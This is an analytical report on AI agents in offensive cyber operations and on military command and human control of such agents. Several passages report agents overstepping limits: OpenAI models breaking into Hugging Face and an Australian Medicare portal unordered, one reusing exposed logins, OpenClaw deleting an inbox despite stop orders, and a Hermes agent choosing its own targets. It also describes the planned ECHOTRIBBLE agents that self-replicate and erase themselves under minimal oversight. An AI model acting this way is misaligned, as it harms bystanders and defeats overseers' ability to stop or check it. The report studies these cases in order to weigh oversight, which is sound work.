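Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went further in at least one attack described in the same report. They collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which give access to cloud accounts, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes another group, including Chinese undergraduates, that used a lead agent to divide the search for software flaws among other agents. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown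 flaws in a month. However, finding a flaw does no harm by itself, and a person can still decide what to do with it.

### An agent that failed where its operator succeeded

Unit 42 got the clearest view of an agent making decisions because the agent made a mistake. The operator, a Chinese speaker who goes by knaithe and KnYuan, sent orders over the messaging app Telegram to an open-source agent called Hermes, which used DeepSeek for reasoning. In response to one order, Hermes started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. This exposed the whole workspace to the internet, including access keys, target lists and session logs.

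The operator had been careful elsewhere, emptying folders of attack code after use, but the choice of one folder exposed the entire operation. Few commanders would think to reserve such a minor tactical step for themselves.

In one session, from 7 May 2026, the agent worked on a single task, and Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from the operator. The agent first looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84. Only one looked vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided Langflow was not worth more effort and compared ten families of software to find a better target. It chose n8n, a popular automation tool, partly because many people had marked the public attack code for it as a favourite.

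A search turned up 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. It then reread the attack code and noticed only at that point that the attack needed a web form open to people who had not logged in. It scanned more than 50 further systems without finding such a form. The recovered record ends there, with no successful break-in.

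The operator had more success with manual attacks on other products than with the agent, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. The operator also spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia and made more effort to hide. Unit 42 counts over 460 targets in all, but that figure combines the agent's attempts with the manual ones, so it is a poor measure of the reach of either.

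This is weak evidence that people are better hackers than agents. The operator and the agent attacked different products through different flaws, so nobody can tell how either would have done against the other's targets. The operator may also have used AI for the manual work. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex in the folders where the attack code was developed, though no chat logs survived to confirm it.

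Unit 42 argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin, because weaker settings on the targets would have let it in. That is true of those servers, but the agent also showed poor judgement by twice choosing a product before establishing whether the conditions for the attack were common. Unit 42 also credits the agent with doing hundreds of hours of targeting analysis in minutes, which seems generous for a session that checked the versions of about 40 servers.

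The session is more informative about command than about skill. In the other two operations, people seem to have picked at least the main victims. This agent picked a product, dropped it, picked another and chose its own sample of servers to attack. Unit 42 describes the autonomous attacks as indiscriminate and aimed at systems inside China, and places the operator in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. Attacking random servers in one's own country can easily attract the local police. If the operator had not specified Chinese targets, the agent's choice put the operator at great risk.

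### What the wider counts can show

Notable cases like these are a poor guide to ordinary practice. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the largest count of real misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's actions to ATT&CK techniques.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69 percent used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Agents did much of this in the GTG-1002 campaign, which makes its operators look unusual even among the hackers Anthropic caught.

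Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share that scored medium or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Eighty percent of the users had worked through Claude Code, but those who used only the chat interface scored about the same. Users who had an agent available evidently did not always let it run the operation.

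The sample probably favours heavy users, because Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. They treat each account as one actor, although GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts. The sample also leaves out attackers who used other companies' models or whom Anthropic never noticed. The data stop in March 2026, before the Taiwan campaign and the DeepSeek session.

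The study does not measure human decisions. An ATT&CK mapping can show that an account took part in lateral movement, but not whether a person approved it. The list of techniques can be the same whether someone asks Claude for each command in turn or leaves an agent to work overnight.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* classifies systems by autonomy and places 39 of 47 offensive systems (83 percent) at Level 3, its highest level. This is compatible with the account study's 6.5 percent because the survey counts systems that researchers built, while the account study counts what banned users did with Claude. Neither measures what share of attacks now runs without human approval.

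The role of AI also varies in other espionage cases from the period. Trend Micro reports that a group it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 compromised six Mexican government bodies in just over a week around New Year 2026, using an AI agent to support the work from the first break-in to movement inside the networks. Lawfare describes a suspected Chinese group, SilkParasite, that spied on governments in Central Asia and used AI only in a supporting role. A group that already has skilled staff and methods that work may see little reason to give an agent more freedom.

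### Attacks that nobody ordered

In all these operations, a person wanted somebody hacked, and in the Taiwan campaign the agents apparently did roughly what their operators hoped. Tenable nevertheless groups the Taiwan and DeepSeek cases with a model that escaped its test environment, because it considers all of them cases of AI systems acting beyond the boundaries their operators intended. That is a strange description of the Taiwan campaign, and it fits two incidents involving OpenAI's agents much better.

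In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The model's operators had given it a test and had not asked it to attack Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware lists the incident among several attacks that new models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta unexpectedly launched during internal testing.

Breached.Company (2026), a site that covers security breaches, reports that the agent went undetected for three days and that the damage forced a significant rebuild of infrastructure. According to the same site, OpenAI later revealed that the agent had also used login details it found exposed online to enter four accounts on other services. No operator directed each step. The site is not a strong source for the scale of the damage, but OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its disclosure about the four accounts.

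Using a password found along the way is the same tactical step as trying the engine supplier's password in the shipyard case. There, an officer had approved an intrusion and could have ruled out other companies beforehand. But the people testing OpenAI's model had no intended victim, so they had no obvious reason to list companies it should leave alone, and a limit covering only expected targets would not have helped.

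The month before, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Nobody had ordered this attack either, and the government could not check for damage during the roughly three months before it learned of the breach.

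On-the-loop supervision of an agent works only if the supervisor notices what the agent is doing and can stop it. At Hugging Face, three days passed before anyone noticed. In a smaller incident, Tom's Hardware reports, OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Meta's director of AI alignment, who had repeatedly told it to stop. The Taiwan attackers built their system partly on the OpenClaw framework, so they too may have been less able to stop a scan of the nuclear safety agency than they thought.

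## Mission orders for software agents in armed forces

Armed forces dealt with a version of this problem long before they had software agents. A commander who sends people out of reach cannot approve everything they do, and they will face situations that nobody planned for. The US Army handles this through mission command, which lets subordinates decide how to achieve what their commander wants. Nichols, the Air Force cyber officer who runs agents at home, wants the US military to command AI agents this way. Whether that is possible depends on what mission command assumes about the people who receive the orders.

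### What mission command assumes

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the doctrine to Prussia. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena, the reformers who rebuilt it realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, wanted orders to state the main objective and each commander's mission, and to leave tactical details to subordinates. He thought that a commander who kept intervening took over others' work and soon had too much to do.

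The modern reason is much the same. No single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with the number of them. This is even more true of someone supervising agents that make several requests a second.

One of the manual's examples comes from the American Civil War. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and to damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could get. Grant gave Sherman no plan of campaign and left him "free to execute" the task in his own way, but asked to see Sherman's plan early. Sherman replied six days later, restating the purpose in his own words, including the need to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant could tell from the reply that Sherman understood the purpose of the campaign.

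A mission order gives the mission, the units taking part, the commander's intent, the concept of operations, each unit's tasks and the minimum necessary coordinating instructions. Commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, and it sets the limits within which subordinates may use their initiative. The U.S. Army warns that a statement of intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. The order should not tell subordinates how to do their tasks or repeat the unit's standing procedures. It should also leave out anything that the force commonly understands, and this omission causes most of the problems when the order is given to an AI agent.

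Commanders who work this way still supervise. They decide how tightly to control each subordinate based on factors such as the risk, the subordinate's training and how unclear the law and ethics of the situation are. For example, the landing phase of an air assault needs tight control, but the manoeuvre on the ground afterwards needs less. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they answer for whatever their subordinates do with that authority.

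The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. It wrote them for people, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff state in their own guidance that mission command "exploits the human element", including judgment and creativity.

### How well an agent fits

Competence is the easiest of the seven to test in an agent. A unit can run the same task a hundred times and count the failures, which it can't do with a lieutenant. Nichols suggests using task results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, as an agent's qualification record. The results he describes are very uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

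Examiners can usually assume that a person who passes a hard test also has the easier skills, but they have to test an agent for those too, preferably in the conditions of the mission. Bass and Shives note in *Expanding Tactical Cyber Operations for Information-Age Warfare* that machine-learning models generally perform best in the context of their training. However, armed forces can rarely rehearse on an enemy's network.

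Mutual trust applies less well to software agents. For the U.S. Army, it depends on competence, character and commitment, which people come to see in each other through shared experience. Subordinates must also trust their commander, because they take more initiative when they expect the commander to back them. An agent has no career at risk and needs no such backing, so only the commander's trust in the agent still applies.

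Trust means something different when the subordinate is a software agent. Nichols says he trusts his agents because he understands their behaviour well enough to limit the risk with guardrails, kill switches and restrictions on their tools. That is closer to an engineer's confidence in a tested machine than to the trust between two officers. It may be good enough, since the Army accepts limited trust when it regroups units quickly in a large war and commanders have to assume that strangers know their jobs. But those strangers fail independently of one another, while a thousand agents can run on the same model, as Nichols points out, and would then share any hidden flaw in it.

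The analogy with soldiers is weakest on shared understanding, which soldiers get from common doctrine, schooling and years of talking to each other. An agent can read the doctrine, the order and the whole planning record faster than any staff officer, but it has no access to what the commander never wrote down, and the commander has no dependable way to find out what the agent is missing.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that good command depends on an imbalance in which the field sends up masses of detail and commanders send down short directives. They want AI to condense the detail and human subordinates to receive the result. Short directives become a weakness if the subordinate is an AI agent, because an agent probably needs more written instruction than a person does.

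An agent may be able to act on commander's intent because, unlike a script, it can at least choose differently when told the purpose of its task. In the Acronis case, agents applied a general instruction to a particular target when they skipped a Honduran military base as out of scope. Nichols is sure that agents can receive intent because he failed to convey it at first, then refined his method until he could. However, his agents buy underpriced computer hardware, and a failure only loses him some of his own money.

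A commander should probably have an agent restate its order and submit a plan, as Sherman did for Grant. Sherman's reply was useful partly because Grant already knew him. A model can write an excellent summary of an order and still depart from it two hundred steps later, so a good restatement is not enough to show that the agent has understood.

### An order to disable a server

The principle of mission orders is easiest to test on an actual order. Suppose two countries are at war and a commander sends this to a cyber team:

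> Team Two will disable the fuel-scheduling server at the enemy's northern depot from 0400 to 1000 on Thursday, so that the armoured brigade there cannot refuel before our ground attack at 0600. By 1000 the brigade should be short of fuel, and the depot's staff should still think they have an ordinary fault. The team will not begin until the signals unit confirms that it has left the depot's network.

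A trained officer would need little more than this and a file of technical details about the server, but an agent would need much more.

| | What the officer takes as understood | What the agent needs in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "disable" | Stop the scheduling for six hours, without wiping the data or damaging the pumps | The permitted methods, a ban on deletion and a way to restore the server |
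| The right server | Check again just before acting, because addresses change | The features that identify the server, and an instruction to stop if any of them differ |
| Other machines | Stay out of networks that belong to anyone else | A list of the networks it may enter, with all others blocked |
| A server that has already failed | Leave it alone and tell the commander | A test for success, and an instruction not to look for another target |
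| A postponed attack | Wait, because acting now would only warn the enemy | A check that the attack is still on, and a time when the order lapses |
| Civilian use | If the server also schedules fuel for a hospital, stop and ask | Examples of civilian uses, and an instruction to stop when in doubt |
| The report | Admit it if the server is still running | The evidence to send with any report of success |

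A current model would probably get many of these judgments right without help, because it has learned from a vast amount of writing about wars and computers. It can usually distinguish disabling a server from destroying one, for example. But the commander cannot know in advance which judgments it will get right. With an officer, the commander can rely on their shared training and on the officer's wish to avoid a court martial.

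Writing everything out produces the kind of long, detailed order that the U.S. Army advises against. Army units keep their orders short by putting routine rules in standing procedures. A cyber unit could likewise write most of the right-hand column once and attach it to every order, which makes the length less of a problem. The Russia-linked group GTG-20006 did something similar with its reusable phishing instructions. A cyber unit can also enforce some rules without relying on the agent, by blocking forbidden addresses from outside.

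The hospital is a harder case because nobody can list every civilian use of a fuel server beforehand, and "stop when in doubt" works only if the agent detects a reason for doubt. Suppose it finds a delivery table with forty customer numbers and no names. An officer might wonder why an armoured brigade has forty customers. The agent might raise the same question, but no wording of the order can guarantee that it will.

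Stating the purpose can also backfire. If the server turns out to be well protected, an agent that knows the brigade must not refuel could target the pumps instead, which would serve the purpose but might start a fire. The commander could leave the purpose out, but then the agent would have no reason to hold back if the attack were called off.

### Initiative and risk

Under mission command, an officer who finds the server protected is supposed to consider alternatives. The U.S. Army calls this disciplined initiative and requires it of subordinates. They follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act to achieve the commander's intent and report when they can. They should contact the commander if there is time. If they are unsure whether to ask or to seize a passing opportunity, they should act, provided they can stay within the intent.

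The manual's example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked any nearby target that looked German or Italian, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. The defenders greatly overestimated their numbers, and some surrendered to much smaller forces.

The paratroopers could recognise an enemy pillbox, but a machine on a network often gives no clear sign of which side it belongs to, and one server may work for both an army and a hospital. An agent that attacked whatever looked hostile would eventually hit a target that was not hostile. Agents also don't lack initiative, as the OpenAI model showed when it left its test and broke into Hugging Face.

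A sensible order for an agent therefore reverses the Army's rule and requires the agent to stop when in doubt. This is safer, but it gives up much of the benefit of mission command when communications fail. The manual also contains a compromise, in which subordinates report what they intend to do and proceed unless the commander forbids it. With agents, that would put the commander on the loop. It would work for a few large decisions a day, if the agent could tell which decisions were large and the commander had time to read its reports.

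Risk acceptance does not carry over to software agents at all. The U.S. Army distinguishes it from gambling, which means risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome. An agent can supply some of that information, such as an estimated 20 percent chance that the depot's staff will notice the intrusion. Accepting that risk means deciding that the brigade's fuel is worth the risk and answering for the decision afterwards. Even Nichols, who strongly favors commanding agents, leaves that responsibility with the commander, partly because an agent has no guilty mind in law.

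### Subordinate or tool

In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, which advises the US government, argues against the analogy between soldiers and AI agents. He says the military trusts 19-year-old Marine corporals with live ammunition partly because they know enough about the world to think "Yeah, I probably shouldn't do that", and that current public AI lacks any comparable understanding of the world.

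That claim is hard to accept if it is about knowledge, because a large model has information about far more of the world than a corporal does. It is stronger if it is about judgment. A corporal's knowledge reliably stops the corporal from doing certain things, even when nobody has mentioned them and they would finish the job, but nobody has shown that an agent's knowledge reliably restrains the agent in the same way.

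Nichols wants to call agents subordinates so that "no human can hide behind what their agents did", which is a good answer to the charge that he is treating software as people. But an artillery commander is already responsible for where the shells land, though nobody calls the shells subordinates. The word "subordinate" adds the idea that the agent may use discretion, which is the part in dispute. It may also encourage a commander to send the fuel-depot order without the right-hand column. "Tool" can mislead too, by suggesting that an agent will do only what its user asks.

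The proposal seems premature because trained US officers often don't have the freedom in cyber operations that mission command would give to an agent. Bass and Shives, of the Naval Postgraduate School, write that the authority to run American cyber operations has stayed largely centralised at the strategic level. They want to pass some of it down to small human teams working under commander's intent, with AI sorting the information and people checking the results.

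Other proposals would put AI in command of people. Matei and Reed cite Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke's warning that people who trust AI too readily could leave it in effective command of human teams. Nichols mentions a British officer's suggestion to promote a robot to corporal, with humans under it, but advises against this for now. He also writes that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders whom the country's leader no longer trusts. If he is right, the military would be using AI to centralise decisions, which is the opposite of mission command.

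### Army Cyber Command's agents

US Army Cyber Command operates and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026), the task force has about eight to ten soldiers and civilians under a lieutenant colonel, and took about 45 days to create and train agents that imitate human workflows. The command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

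Every agent gets a job that a human in the cyber force also does, such as data engineer, host analyst or exploitation analyst. Eubank, the command's head, said in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) that each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, and trains to the same standard as a person before it goes on a mission. If it makes a mistake, it goes back for retraining.

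Using human job standards gives the command a ready-made list of skills to test. But the people who wrote those standards could assume that the candidate was a person, so they had no need to test, for example, whether a host analyst would enter a stranger's account to finish an assignment. Retraining can also change behaviour that the agent has already passed tests on. Nichols proposes that technical officers revalidate a model each time a unit retrains it.

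By August, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" and agents on its red team, which plays the attacker in exercises. In October, Eubank said it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, a defensive unit, made up of agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, he said the agents started in a sandbox and moved over time to the Army's part of the Defense Department network. He also said none of them "have strayed to this point", but this is the commander's own assessment, and the command has published no records that would let others check it.

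Ceder of Military Times reports that a governance board within the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised or must keep a human involved. Until the board decides, people watch the agents do routine work. Eubank told MeriTalk (2026) and others at an Army conference that every machine team checks in daily with a human team, which reviews its work and orders retraining if necessary. He also said all work was "safeguarded" with a human in the loop.

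A daily review takes place after the agent has acted, so it does not put anyone in the loop. Eubank had said in August that humans were "in and on the loop", which may be more accurate, as the command may require approval for some actions and review the rest afterwards. He also said that an agent could finish in two days what took a support analyst six months, so the daily reviewers can hardly redo its work.

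Eubank was firmest about risk, saying, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." This partly restates Army doctrine, under which commanders always keep responsibility. But human subordinates do accept risks within their commander's intent, and these agents may not, so the command isn't currently practising mission command with them. It treats them like new recruits who are, in Eubank's words, "only allowed to do so much".

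He expects to loosen the limits gradually, and a war could speed this up. After a wargame with technology executives earlier in 2026, he told his staff to develop a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked at the same briefing whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk during a conflict.

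For its next test, under Project Griffin, the Army wants defensive agents that respond to intruders on its own networks within limits set by a human operator. DefenseScoop reports that the tool must keep a complete audit trail of its actions. Eubank still said the main question is whether "we as humans" are ready to let an agent act. He has said that the command also uses AI to attack networks but has given no details of any attack, so the public record of how the command supervises AI is almost entirely about defence.

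### ECHOTRIBBLE

The same command has asked industry for offensive agents that work with far less supervision. The programme is codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE and officially called the Agentic C2 Framework Tool. "C2" stands for command and control, which hackers usually take to mean the channel they use to steer software inside a victim's network.

Part of the programme is public. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes a call for companies to submit white papers, dated 16 July 2026, on the US government's contracting website. The call was for software that could find its way through a network unaided and "neutralize" whatever threats or targets it found there. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit in Georgia, is developing the tool with the command. According to the Center's project page, the agent should also move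 stealthily, work even in networks with no internet connection, and "operate with minimal human oversight".

Those words alone could describe a defensive tool. The evidence of an offensive purpose comes from contractor documents that Sam Biddle reported on in The Intercept. According to a question-and-answer document, the programme is mainly for offensive missions, and neutralising a target means disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. The agents are to report back as little as possible and destroy themselves when they finish. Slides for a vendor event on 24 June show an agent on a laptop finding other devices on its own and making copies of itself built for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Tom's Hardware calls the documents leaked, which is misleading for the notice and the project page, which were public.

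Operators could give the agents preset triggers that determine what to attack and where. Unlike commander's intent, a trigger fixes a condition in advance and doesn't have to give a reason. At the fuel depot, the trigger might be a certain scheduling program running at a certain address. This would help the agent find the right server, but it wouldn't help if the commander had postponed the ground attack or if the server also supplied a hospital. An agent that communicates as little as possible may also be hard to recall.

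Eubank promised a human in the loop four days after the command finished assessing proposals for ECHOTRIBBLE. He was talking about current work and ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile. The governance board gives an agent more freedom after people have watched it work, and they can observe little of an agent that reports little and erases itself. The command could observe the agent on test networks, but these would show how it behaves around hospitals only if their builders had thought to include them.

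It is not known whether ECHOTRIBBLE has produced a working tool. Tom's Hardware reports that the Army received 65 white papers and had narrowed them to five by the end of an assessment event on 6 to 8 October. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, citing Gizmodo, says that one candidate was chosen on 8 October for a future contract, which the other accounts do not confirm. The command did not answer Biddle's questions, including how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage. "Minimal human oversight" could mean that an officer approves each new network before an agent enters it, or that the last human decision is to load the agent onto the first laptop.

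## What makes human control meaningful

Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued since 2013 about how much human involvement counts as control. Most were thinking of weapons that fire at people, such as armed drones. The same problem arises when an officer loads an attack agent onto a laptop and walks away, because the officer was involved but may know very little about what happens next.

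### A phrase from the debate on weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. A British minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier, though, the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Article 36 objected that simply promising human control rules out very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission.

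The organisation wanted the people planning each attack to have enough information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. It also wanted one of them to take a positive action to start the attack, and all of them to be accountable for the outcome. On this view, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that people should have considered separately.

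Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, has no real control. They conclude that meaningful control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

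They use "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system can intervene in place of a person. A program that cuts off a misbehaving agent within a millisecond could therefore contribute to human control, as long as some identifiable person answers for what happens. This makes the idea usable for agents that send several requests a second.

In a second paper, Article 36 (2016) warned that autonomy could stretch the meaning of "attack". One attack can already include several strikes on several objects. If commanders let weapons operate over larger areas and for longer, they may start to treat a whole operation as one attack and make a single judgment about actions they should have judged separately. Commanders always have less control over a weapon that operates over a larger area and for longer in equally complex surroundings.

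An intrusion can stretch in the same way. The officer in the shipyard case could approve entry to one login server, to the shipyard's whole network, or to the networks of everyone it does business with. The agents might take the same first step under all three approvals, but the officer knows much less about what the third one covers.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) presents a philosophical theory of meaningful human control, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

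The first is tracking, which requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and it must be possible to demonstrate and verify this. The test is how the system would behave if the circumstances were different. It would have to register whether children were at the target, and change its behaviour if a change in the facts gave its users a reason to change their plans.

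A system can get every answer right and still fail. For example, one program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car, but responsibility for the crash traces back to the decision to drink.

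A system can meet either condition and fail the other. Suppose the agent sent to the fuel depot must leave hospital systems alone. It left them alone in every test, but only because all the test hospitals had "hospital" in their machine names. The commander has the test results, could have noticed this, and knows who will be blamed if the agent attacks a hospital. The operation meets the tracing condition because the commander could have understood how the agent behaves. It fails the tracking condition because the agent responds to a word in a machine's name rather than to the presence of patients.

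Now suppose a better agent that recognises hospitals under any name, and a network where hospitals are the only civilian users. The agent responds to the reasons that matter there, so it meets the tracking condition. But its engineers, who know its limits, assume that the commander will decide when to use it. The commander accepts the blame but wrongly believes that the agent can recognise every kind of civilian system, and has had no training that would correct this belief. No one both knows the agent's limits and accepts the blame for its use, so the tracing condition is not met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and commanders and call it a responsibility gap.

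### Control over steps that nobody sees

One argument is that how much human control an agent needs depends on the network it operates in. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, only had to recognise a particular type of industrial controller on an isolated network, and it could do that without help. On the open internet, soldiers and civilians share much of the infrastructure, so someone has to judge whether the harm to civilians is excessive, and no one can reduce that judgment to a measurement. On this view, people might let an agent act alone on an isolated network but would have to stay involved on the open internet.

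In the wider debate on weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly argue that a single definition of control for all weapons and uses is generally too permissive or too restrictive. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, want commanders to adjust a system's autonomy to the mission and its risks, with compulsory human checkpoints when the situation escalates. They accept that human involvement at the design stage can be meaningful, as long as people can still understand, challenge or override what the system does.

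An officer who works this way needs to know the agent's surroundings before deciding how much autonomy to give it. This is difficult in hacking because the agent's first task is often to discover those surroundings. The agents in the Taiwan campaign started at one portal and found 21 connected systems. A degree of control that suited the portal might not have suited those systems, so someone would have had to reconsider it as the agents found more of them.

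*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that take too many steps for anyone to review. It covers AI agents in general, and its main example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while checking for patterns afterwards would catch some kinds of harm too late. The paper proposes that the person in charge also exercise oversight in advance, by writing the reasons for the work into the delegation.

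They call the result a normative agenda. It sets out the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations that should guide the agent when the rules don't settle what to do, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a person. The long written order for the fuel depot included most of these. Baum and colleagues add an explanation of why the considerations matter so much. In their example, the agent has a good reason for turning down each meeting, but the overall pattern is wrong because most of the people it turns away that week are students, whom the research leader has a duty to supervise.

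Agents in an intrusion could go wrong in the same way. Trying each new password might be a sensible next step, but by evening the service could be inside the networks of six of the shipyard's suppliers. A limit on attempts per machine would not prevent this. Telling the agents that the service wants no dispute with any other government might prevent it, provided that they act on that instruction and have a defined trigger for asking a human.

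Baum and colleagues also expect the person to read the record after each run, compare the whole course of action with the agenda, and revise the agenda before the next run. If nobody can read the record, or the agent cannot reliably follow the agenda, they think people should hold off using the agent for high-risk work. The self-erasing agents planned for ECHOTRIBBLE would not meet these conditions.

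They also hold the person answerable for unforeseeable harm, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. This "strict moral answerability" is a duty to explain and justify, and the person is blamed only if the explanation fails.

Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out organisations, groups of people who share oversight, and agents that negotiate with each other, so the account fits a lone hacker better than an intelligence service. They also admit that written agendas and regular inspections can become a ritual that gives an illusion of control.

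### Objections and replies

Critics have said from the start that the term "meaningful human control" is vague. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were using it to mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks. More than a decade later, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

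Article 36 replied that critics were fixating on the word "meaningful", and that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague until states worked out which elements of control they required. *Command Responsibility* (2021) points out that vagueness can also help governments reach agreement. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and according to Wood (2026), the UN group that discusses autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

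That answer suits diplomats, who have years to fill in the details, but it is little help to an officer deciding tonight whether to deploy agents on a network. Tracking and tracing help the officer more, because a unit can change one fact in a test and see whether the agent acts differently. Some vagueness remains, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that whose reasons are relevant, and how reliably a system must respond to them, depend on the situation.

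Another complaint is that strict readings demand more control than any commander has over human troops. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, calls for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". But the commanders of the paratroopers scattered across Sicily in 1943 had no such control, and armies still regard what those soldiers did as a success. Wood argues that such readings are disguised bans. They would rule out missile defences that have protected ships for decades and defensive cyber tools that must act faster than a person can. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, avoid the problem by starting from how people use weapons today. They look for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an action is lawful, a tested weapon and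 trained operators.

The best reply to the comparison with troops is in Article 36's second paper, which argues that the law of war addresses human beings. A machine does not apply the law, even if its programming produces the same result. A paratrooper out of radio contact could still look at a farmhouse and decide not to shoot. When a commander loses contact with an agent, no person is left to make that decision. This defeats the comparison with troops but does not answer Wood's point about missile defences, which have no person inside them either.

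Wood agrees that machines make no decisions, but draws the opposite conclusion, that control can lie entirely in design and planning. If only people decide, then whoever sets a weapon's limits has already made the decision. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out, and holds that only the policy loop matters for control.

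The main example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot distinguish a tank from a bulldozer. A careful commander still protects farmers by using it at night, away from farms and building sites, with a limited range and a timer that switches it off.

Wood also argues against tracking as a condition for control. A thermostat tracks no moral reasons, yet its owner controls the temperature. If the owner forgets to change the setting when a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms visits, the owner has neglected a duty but has not lost control of the thermostat.

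Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already accepted part of this. They argue that control does not require anyone to be present at the moment of action, and that a system may respond to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead of its operator's. But they object to the assumption that following today's targeting procedures is enough, because commanders may not understand the machine well enough to plan around its weaknesses. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise consider control too permissive when it is exercised only at the planning stage.

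Wood's case is weaker for AI agents than for tank-hunting weapons because it depends on limits that hold after launch. A weapon carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, but an agent that starts with a network scanner may have an administrator's password an hour later, and it can write attack code it did not have when the officer approved its task. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field and says that open-ended programs need narrow limits on place and time. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of a five-mile range is a list of permitted addresses enforced by separate software that the agent cannot change. Control by planning is convincing where a unit has limits like that, and much less so where the limits exist only in the agent's instructions.

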